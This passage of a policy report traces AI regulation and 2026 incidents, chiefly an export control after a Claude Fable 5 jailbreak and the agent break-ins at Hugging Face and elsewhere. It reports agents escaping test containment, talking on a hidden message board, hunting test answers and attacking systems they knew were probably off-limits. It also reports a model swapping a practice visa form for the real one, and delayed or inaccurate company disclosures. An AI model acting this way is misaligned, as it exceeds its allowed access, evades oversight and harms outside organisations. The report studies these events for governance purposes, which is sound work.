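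Identifiable victims seem to matter more to legislators. Families campaigned for SB 243 and for the deepfake laws, much as a letter from Joan Nidiffer's mother helped the drug bill of 1938. The FCC acted quickly without an identifiable victim. Having victims is also often not enough to produce a rule. Richards and colleagues describe three false arrests in Detroit after police relied on facial recognition. One lawsuit succeeded and the police changed their procedures, but the arrests produced no national rule.

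Having a bill ready before the incident was useful but not essential. Padilla introduced SB 243 three months after the first lawsuit, although its main provisions, such as referring people to crisis services, were already familiar from other settings. This is weak evidence against the idea that a measure must predate the incident.

Eight well-known cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that, and seven of them led to some official action, which is far from typical of incidents in the database. The results were modest. None of the incidents led to an independent authority with new powers, though the Dutch department came closest.

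### Two laws without an accident

The two broadest AI laws of the period did not follow any single incident. The European Commission proposed one of them, the EU AI Act, in April 2021, after about three years of expert groups and consultations. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, so a successful product changed the law more than any accident did. The Act became law in 2024.

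California's SB 53 grew out of a failed bill. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argued that legislators should use modelling, simulations and the history of other industries as well as evidence of harms that have already happened. It also recommended whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, contains versions of both. Like the EU AI Act, it requires developers to report certain serious incidents.

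These laws show that legislatures, like the scientists at Asilomar, can act on a forecast. It is uncertain whether such laws will last. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the EU Act's rules for high-risk systems, before most of them had taken effect. A law passed without a disaster may have fewer defenders, but Congress also began loosening Dodd-Frank, which followed the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, within eight years of passing it.

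## The June 2026 export control on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a day after hearing of a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, a new AI model, the US government barred foreigners from using it. The company that made the model then switched it off for everyone. No harm from the jailbreak has come to light. As with Italy's action against ChatGPT, a regulator used powers it already had.

### From release to return

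In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had given selected organisations a model called Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers found them.

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Both were built on the same new model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests).

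Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past the safeguards and that the company promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. This version comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that another unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

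On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and a person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone.

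Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed blocked. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after about 18 days offline.

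### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the shutdown, described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added on 30 June that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had tried that case on eight other models, including small and older ones, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

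Anthropic attributed the result to how it sets its classifiers, which block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. On this account, the jailbreak got into the margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it.

The comparison with weaker models is the best published evidence that the jailbreak was minor. But it comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back and had recently filed to sell shares to the public. It also shows only what the technique achieved on the flaws that Amazon tried. If weak models can pass every part of a test, the test can't show what a much stronger model would do with harder problems. That would require using the same technique on harder targets, and Anthropic's published account describes no such test.

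Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws, thought there had been no real jailbreak. Anthropic had privately given her Amazon's unpublished paper, and she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she argued that the model had done defensive work that security staff need every day, and that any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defence. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was publicly criticising a department she advises. But she is not neutral, because Anthropic chose her and she signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

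Anthropic's position is less sweeping than Moussouris's. It accepted that the technique had bypassed a safeguard, which is enough to make it a jailbreak. Her real objection is that the safeguard should never have covered such work. Kahn (2026) reported that she also found the technique easy to use. That makes the officials' worry a little more reasonable, since attackers can adopt an easy technique sooner.

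### The government's case

Officials could point to Anthropic's own warnings, made for months, that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong guardrails. If a release is acceptable only because of its guardrails, a gap in them matters even before anyone uses it to do harm.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the President on AI, defended the export control on the social network X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Other officials told Politico that they had begged Anthropic for hours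 and used export controls as a last resort, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. But the company had already reviewed a report it believed was behind the order, and Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow, so both sides seem to have known which finding they were discussing. They disagreed about what a company must do when someone finds a small gap in the safeguards of a very capable model.

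Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The repair that officials wanted was therefore possible, but it took far longer than 90 minutes. The new classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, as Moussouris had warned.

Nobody had an agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. In April the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank. No export control followed. An administration official gave Axios a reason for treating the models differently, which was that no other model on the market exceeded the capability level of Mythos. A broad jailbreak of a weaker model could be more or less dangerous than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one, and in June neither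 companies nor governments had a common way to compare them. (Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale with four criteria.)

### Other reasons for the order

The jailbreak may not have been the main reason for the export control. Lutnick's letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House never raised this in their talks.

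Officials had also lost some trust in the company before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos and later told it about roughly 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If that is right, the remedy was proposed before the incident, as Kingdon's theory predicts.

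Critics suspected that a grudge was behind the export control. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. In August a federal judge struck down the label and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, but the ruling concerned the Pentagon, so it is only weak evidence about the Commerce Department's motives.

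Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said such assessments are the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their finding correctly, it makes an emergency order harder to explain, though strong safeguards can still have a gap.

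| Claim | Who makes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic, which wanted its product back | The names of the models, but not Amazon's paper |
| The paper shows ordinary defensive work | Moussouris, who got it from Anthropic | Little while the paper stays private |
| Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model | Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic | Little, since the calls were private |
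| A China-linked group may have used Mythos | One unnamed person | Nothing |
| The safeguards were extraordinarily strong | CAISI's researchers, according to Anthropic | Anthropic's summary |

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler testified that "is informed" letters don't need their approval and that they did not review this one.

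The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India has exported them to India. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreigners.

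Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rule probably does not cover people who merely use a model. They send questions over the internet and get answers, but never see the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make it work. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. However, giving access to Anthropic employees who handle the weights probably is a release.

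The government's best reply is that a rival can train a copy of a model on a huge number of its answers, a technique called distillation, so letting people use the model gradually gives the technology away. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the similar possibility of distillation should turn a model's answers into exports.

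In his letter, Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he restricted foreigners from every country. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

No court has ruled on the order or the legal theory behind it, so the government can use that theory again. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

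The export control also contradicted the administration's stated policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that asked AI companies to voluntarily show the government their most capable models before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later the government imposed what critics described as a licensing system, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

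### What Anthropic promised

DW reported that Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic in his letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement gave more detail.

| Promise | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block the reported technique | Done before Fable 5 returned |
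| Let outside researchers submit jailbreaks | Programme opened in July |
| Agree a severity scale with other companies | Draft published in July, still an early draft in late November |
| Join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws | White House launched it by mid-July |
| Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards | Details undisclosed |
| Tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks | Details undisclosed |
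| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Details undisclosed |
| Work towards a voluntary standard for all leading developers | Partly overtaken by the White House accord of September |

Outsiders can confirm the public promises more easily than the private ones, which mattered more to the government. Anthropic published the draft scale soon after Fable 5 returned, and Moussouris wrote about the new clearinghouse in July. For the rest, the public has to rely on Lutnick, who said at the start of September, in an interview for Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), "They've done what we asked." He gave no details, and he had negotiated the deal, so he had a reason to call it a success.

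The improvement was also partly due to personal relationships. Lutnick addressed his June letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than Amodei. Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to repair the relationship, and in September he appeared with Lutnick at a G20 meeting. An arrangement that depends on how well Brown and Lutnick get along could collapse when either of them leaves.

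### A deal that set a precedent

Measured by the four tests of a standing regime, the episode left very little behind. BIS already had a legal basis, staff and the power to punish violations, but the order did not create a permanent programme for overseeing AI models, and the controls themselves lasted less than three weeks. What survives is an agreement between one company and one department. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so, and no right to a hearing or an appeal. (Spencer Fane is the law firm that represented Legion LegalTech against the government, but the point is sound.)

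The episode matters mainly as a practical precedent, not a legal one. The June executive order sets out a path that includes giving the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The path is still formally voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. The official who spoke to Axios went further and said that any future model above the Mythos level would have to go through the government first.

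OpenAI, which had no part in the dispute, released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a government request. The executive order may have influenced this decision as much as what had happened to Anthropic did.

Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on releasing advanced models but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

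This looks like a small version of Higgs's ratchet, since the restriction is gone but the government has shown that it is willing to impose one. It is also fragile, like the American policies on dangerous pathogens, because when one official exercises a power by letter, a successor can drop it as easily as use it again.

### If the finding had gone through an agreed channel

Amazon reported the finding to the model's maker first, as coordinated disclosure requires. But Jassy spoke to the government two days after the model's release, and the companies had not agreed on a deadline for a repair. Nobody was responsible for checking the finding before officials acted on it.

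CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for such reports. The agencies would reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, grade its severity and choose a response to match. In June, government testers would have made the comparison with weaker models at the start. If they had agreed with Anthropic, the company could have trained its new classifier while Fable 5 stayed available. If they had found something worse, Lutnick would have had written evidence for his order, and perhaps a narrower remedy than barring every foreigner.

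An agreed channel would not have removed the other reasons for the order. Grading a jailbreak does not help determine whether a Glasswing member has ties to China. If the NSA already wanted export controls, a finding that the jailbreak was minor might only have postponed them.

Much would also depend on who received the reports. American pilots trusted NASA, but not the regulator that could punish them. Amazon had less to fear than a pilot because it was reporting another company's product, although it was putting its own investment at risk. Anthropic or OpenAI would be in the pilot's position when deciding whether to tell officials about a flaw in its own model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that companies might become less open with the government.

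The agencies CNAS chose would do little to reassure the companies, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and the NSA reportedly lobbied for it. Companies would probably report more to a body with no power over them, but that body would need a fast way to alert officials to a truly dangerous jailbreak.

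## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the government response

The June export control was a reaction to a jailbreak. In July, OpenAI disclosed a control incident in which its AI agents had broken into another company's systems during a test without anyone telling them to. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. By early December, the US government had responded with a pledge, a task force, voluntary practices and deadlines, but Congress had not required companies to report such incidents.

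### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online, exchanged notes on an improvised message board and looked for the answers to the test. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that they compromised credentials on four other platforms.

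The design of the test helps explain the agents' persistence. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

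OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and a security team closed some of the gaps and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not realise that the agents had been communicating. The information did not even get from one team to another within the company, whereas United's warning before the crash of TWA Flight 514 failed to reach other airlines.

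Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous AI agent, without knowing whose it was. It had also contacted the FBI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. Saunders notes in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam* that Hugging Face's co-founder gave Reuters the same dates for the intrusion, so the victim and the company responsible agree on the basic timeline.

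OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training. It published a technical report on 26 August. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an outside investigation the same day. Three researchers had spent a total of six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7–13 July. The missed signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems therefore got much less outside scrutiny. The researchers also needed OpenAI's agreement to be there, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash without the airline's consent.

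### What other companies disclosed

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) shows how quickly other disclosures followed. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three real organisations during security exercises with fictional targets. It had found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and it later reported a fourth. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company. After questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

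These cases are not fully independent. A contractor called Irregular ran the tests for both Meta and Google, and its spokesperson said that Meta's case involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Counting each company as a separate case would therefore overstate the evidence.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines had also got into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The portal holds aggregate figures, and both OpenAI and the government believe the agent saw no personal records. People still disagree about whether this was a hack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays an analysis by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, which found that the portal may have been open to guests. But according to OpenAI's own public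 account, the agent ran commands and retrieved credentials, which is well beyond what a guest would normally do.

In October Anthropic disclosed two stranger episodes. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, but the department processed none of them. In another test, in July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

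The well-known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of incidents. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites a report that puts the number at the leading companies in the tens of thousands.

### How long the companies took

| Incident | When it happened | Company detected it | Company told those affected or a government | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
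| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July | 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Probably by late July | Unclear | 18 September |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) estimates that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. Since the hacks happened in May, that wait must have started when Google found out about them.

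The delays had different causes. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false tip, but told the police soon afterwards. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the Medicare case, then another four to tell anyone in Australia. Slow detection points to weak monitoring, but a company decides how soon to report what it has found. A reporting deadline that runs from the date of discovery would have made little difference in Philadelphia, and it could discourage companies from looking for incidents.

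Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was the most prominent critic. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australian officials were furious about the wait. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and said Altman did not mention the incident. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, and apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

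OpenAI's first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes the company's email of 10 September, which reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's public account later that month listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. An earlier notice might have contained the same mistake, but the agency could have started checking its own systems in August.

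The Australian government lost time too. Even prompt disclosure can achieve little if nobody at the receiving end is responsible for acting on it. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September.

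The Philadelphia police were among Anthropic's critics, complaining that it took about two months to detect and report the tip. Anthropic had at least reported the visa applications to the government itself. Google's handling of publicity is harder to defend, since it spoke only when a newspaper asked.

### A pledge and a task force

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of each company:

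1. Controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. These should also prevent unintended hacking.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

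The accord is two pages long and creates no legal duties. It says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

At about the same time, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this started a 120-day window, ending around 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The task force asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including the control of models. No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael,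 a defence undersecretary, was assigned to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

### From threats to leniency

The task force had already made its first demand after Anthropic's October disclosures, declaring that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the task force threatened consequences without specifying any. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report this kind of incident, so the task force had no obvious power to impose this duty. Senior figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that existing liability law would improve safety more than new rules would. Lawyers doubted that, because few precedents settle who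 pays when an agent causes harm that neither its maker nor its user asked for.

On 16 October three federal agencies gave companies a clearer idea of what to report. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Their voluntary practices cover the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains the two main definitions:

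- In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the limits its operator set or human oversight of it. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. It does not count if the main cause was someone manipulating the agent.
- A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

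The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that reveal any tampering, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Companies can report incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

Agents at OpenAI reached the internet in late May against their operator's restrictions. Under these definitions, that looks like a control incident, even though it affected no outsiders at that point. A report then could have alerted officials, and more senior people at OpenAI, over six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The practices also cover near misses, which NHTSA declined to collect under its crash-reporting order for automated cars. But unlike that order, the practices are voluntary.

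The administration changed its approach in November. According to an unnamed official cited in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), task force officials at a White House meeting on November 12 advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report more. The official said the old standards for punishing security failures may discourage companies from sharing important information.

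The idea resembles the waiver that American pilots get for reporting their mistakes, but it offers less certainty. Pilots rely on a published policy, while AI companies have only advice that officials gave in a private meeting. After the June export control, companies may also be wary of reporting to the NSA or NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

Federal leniency does not protect a company from the states either. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records about Hugging Face, and Alabama's attorney general then subpoenaed documents. California opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, four days after the White House meeting. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. Hoefer had warned two weeks earlier that a frank report of what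 failed and what engineers knew helps prevent further incidents but is also useful to anyone suing over the one it describes.

On 3 December the six companies agreed to deadlines for the accord, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

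The Justice Department published guidance on the same day. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that federal prosecutors will use it when they review the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI, and that officials stressed controls on agents and independent testing. This could give companies a reason to take such measures seriously, since prosecutors can already bring cases.

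### Europe and Congress

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European Union's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful models under the EU AI Act. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. OpenAI may not have been required to report the break-in, because the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover this kind of break-in. The investigation could settle how far the reporting duty extends.

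On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the main proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would apply to companies with $500 million in AI revenue, for models that took at least $100 million of computing to train. The bill has not become law.

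### Whether hype leads to the wrong fixes

A week after the announcement, the law professor Kate Klonick criticised both the bill and the story behind it. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described its models as so capable that they had broken out, when it could as truthfully have described a company that lowered its safeguards and built a poor enclosure. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel, who uses it for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so also serves as advertising. OpenAI was expected to go public soon, and it had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for defence. Klonick does not suggest that OpenAI staged the break-in.

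She worries that a wrong diagnosis will lead to a wrong law. Blaming a machine for being too powerful makes an off switch look like the answer, but a switch would not address a company testing unreleased models behind weak barriers, with no outside oversight, no duty to warn anyone and no clear liability. A poor remedy would also be hard to replace, as with the cookie notices on websites. She prefers mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of how companies contain their models, liability for harm to third parties, and security standards for internal tests.

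Carpenter and Sin made a similar argument about the FDA and the poisoned elixir of 1937, but in July the first interpretation came from the company at fault.

The evidence supports Klonick on containment. OpenAI missed signs for weeks, and a faulty test environment contributed to the incidents at other companies. But her conclusion that the models got out because "someone left the door open" is incomplete. In extracts published by OpenAI, agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and went on anyway. Better barriers would have stopped those agents, but they are less help with an agent that needs the internet for its work, or with one that swaps a practice form for a real one. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, takes a middle position, treating the episode both as a major security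 failure that OpenAI turned into publicity and as evidence of a real problem that extends well beyond one company.

Her fear about the wrong fixes has not come true so far. The kill switch bill has stalled, and even that bill includes incident reporting. Since September, the administration has asked mainly for audits, internal controls and incident reports. These are much like the measures on her list, but she wanted them to be mandatory, and they are not.

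### The four tests

| Element | Legal basis | Staff and budget | Power to compel | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and its deadlines | No | Only the companies' own | No | Depends on the signatories |
| Super Intelligence Force | The President's decision | Officials with other jobs | None of its own | 120-day window |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Voluntary guidance | Yes, in existing agencies | No | Too early to tell |
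| Advice to limit liability | No | Existing agencies | No, it relaxes existing powers | 12 months, perhaps longer |
| California's lawsuit | Existing law | Yes | Yes, through the courts | Ends with the case |
| EU AI Office's investigation | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | The office should outlast the case |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it passes | Unclear | Fines, if it passes | Not yet law |

Only the lawsuit and the EU investigation pass the first three tests, and both rest on laws and offices that existed before the break-ins. In earlier AI controversies, too, the fastest responses came from regulators that already had jurisdiction. None of the new American measures can compel a company to do anything. The agencies' practices are the most likely to last, because permanent staff can keep revising them after the task force's period ends.

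### A regime in formation, or a substitute for one

On an optimistic reading, a regime is forming quickly by historical standards. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and within another ten weeks officials had added dates, definitions and places to send reports. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. Arrangements without legal powers can also last, as INPO and the Basel Committee have for decades. If a worse incident happens, Congress will have working definitions and some experience of audits to draw on, much as it had Bache's steamboat bill in 1852.

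The other reading is that the pledges are meant to make a law unnecessary. Trump has said that the companies should police themselves, and his task force moved from threats to leniency in about five weeks. Voluntary measures have taken the place of rules before, on airline delays and towing vessels. The audits also have a gap, because each company hires its own auditor, as Enron did, and the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

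In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. OpenAI published a long technical report and gave outsiders access, and it now faces a lawsuit and an EU investigation. This only weakly supports their point, because OpenAI's incident was also the most serious of those disclosed. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have investigative powers. They also want reporting duties to cover unreleased models that companies use internally, since those were the models that got out.

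For the United States, the second reading fits the facts better so far. The new measures have not yet required any company to do anything it had not agreed to do. That could change if the task force's work leads to a statute, or if Michael's reporting system gets a permanent office and is backed by a legal duty.

Australia might pass a law sooner. Its government has set up a taskforce on the Medicare incident and is considering dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, although as far as anyone knows, the agent did not access any patient records.

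## Experiments and field studies on admitting failures

OpenAI was open about the Hugging Face break-in and still faced a lawsuit and a European investigation, but a single case can't show whether saying less would have served it better. Researchers in psychology, medicine and computer security have compared larger numbers of people and organisations that admitted failures with others that didn't, although few studied anything like an AI company.

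### Breaking the news first

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Psychologists test the tactic by giving all participants the same bad news and varying who discloses it.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six such experiments with 1,573 people, mostly Canadian students. In the main one, 201 students read about Brian, a politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team then accepted money from a banned donor. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.8 on average if an oversight committee revealed the donation, and at 4.8 if he revealed it himself. The rating rose to 5.6 if he also explained why he had come forward, and to 5.7 if he explained how he had found the mistake.

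Across all six experiments the benefit was smaller. The correlation between confessing first and being trusted was 0.13, so who broke the news accounted for less than 2% of the variation in people's ratings. (The paper prints the same figure for the extra benefit of explaining why, but its own test statistics imply about half that.)

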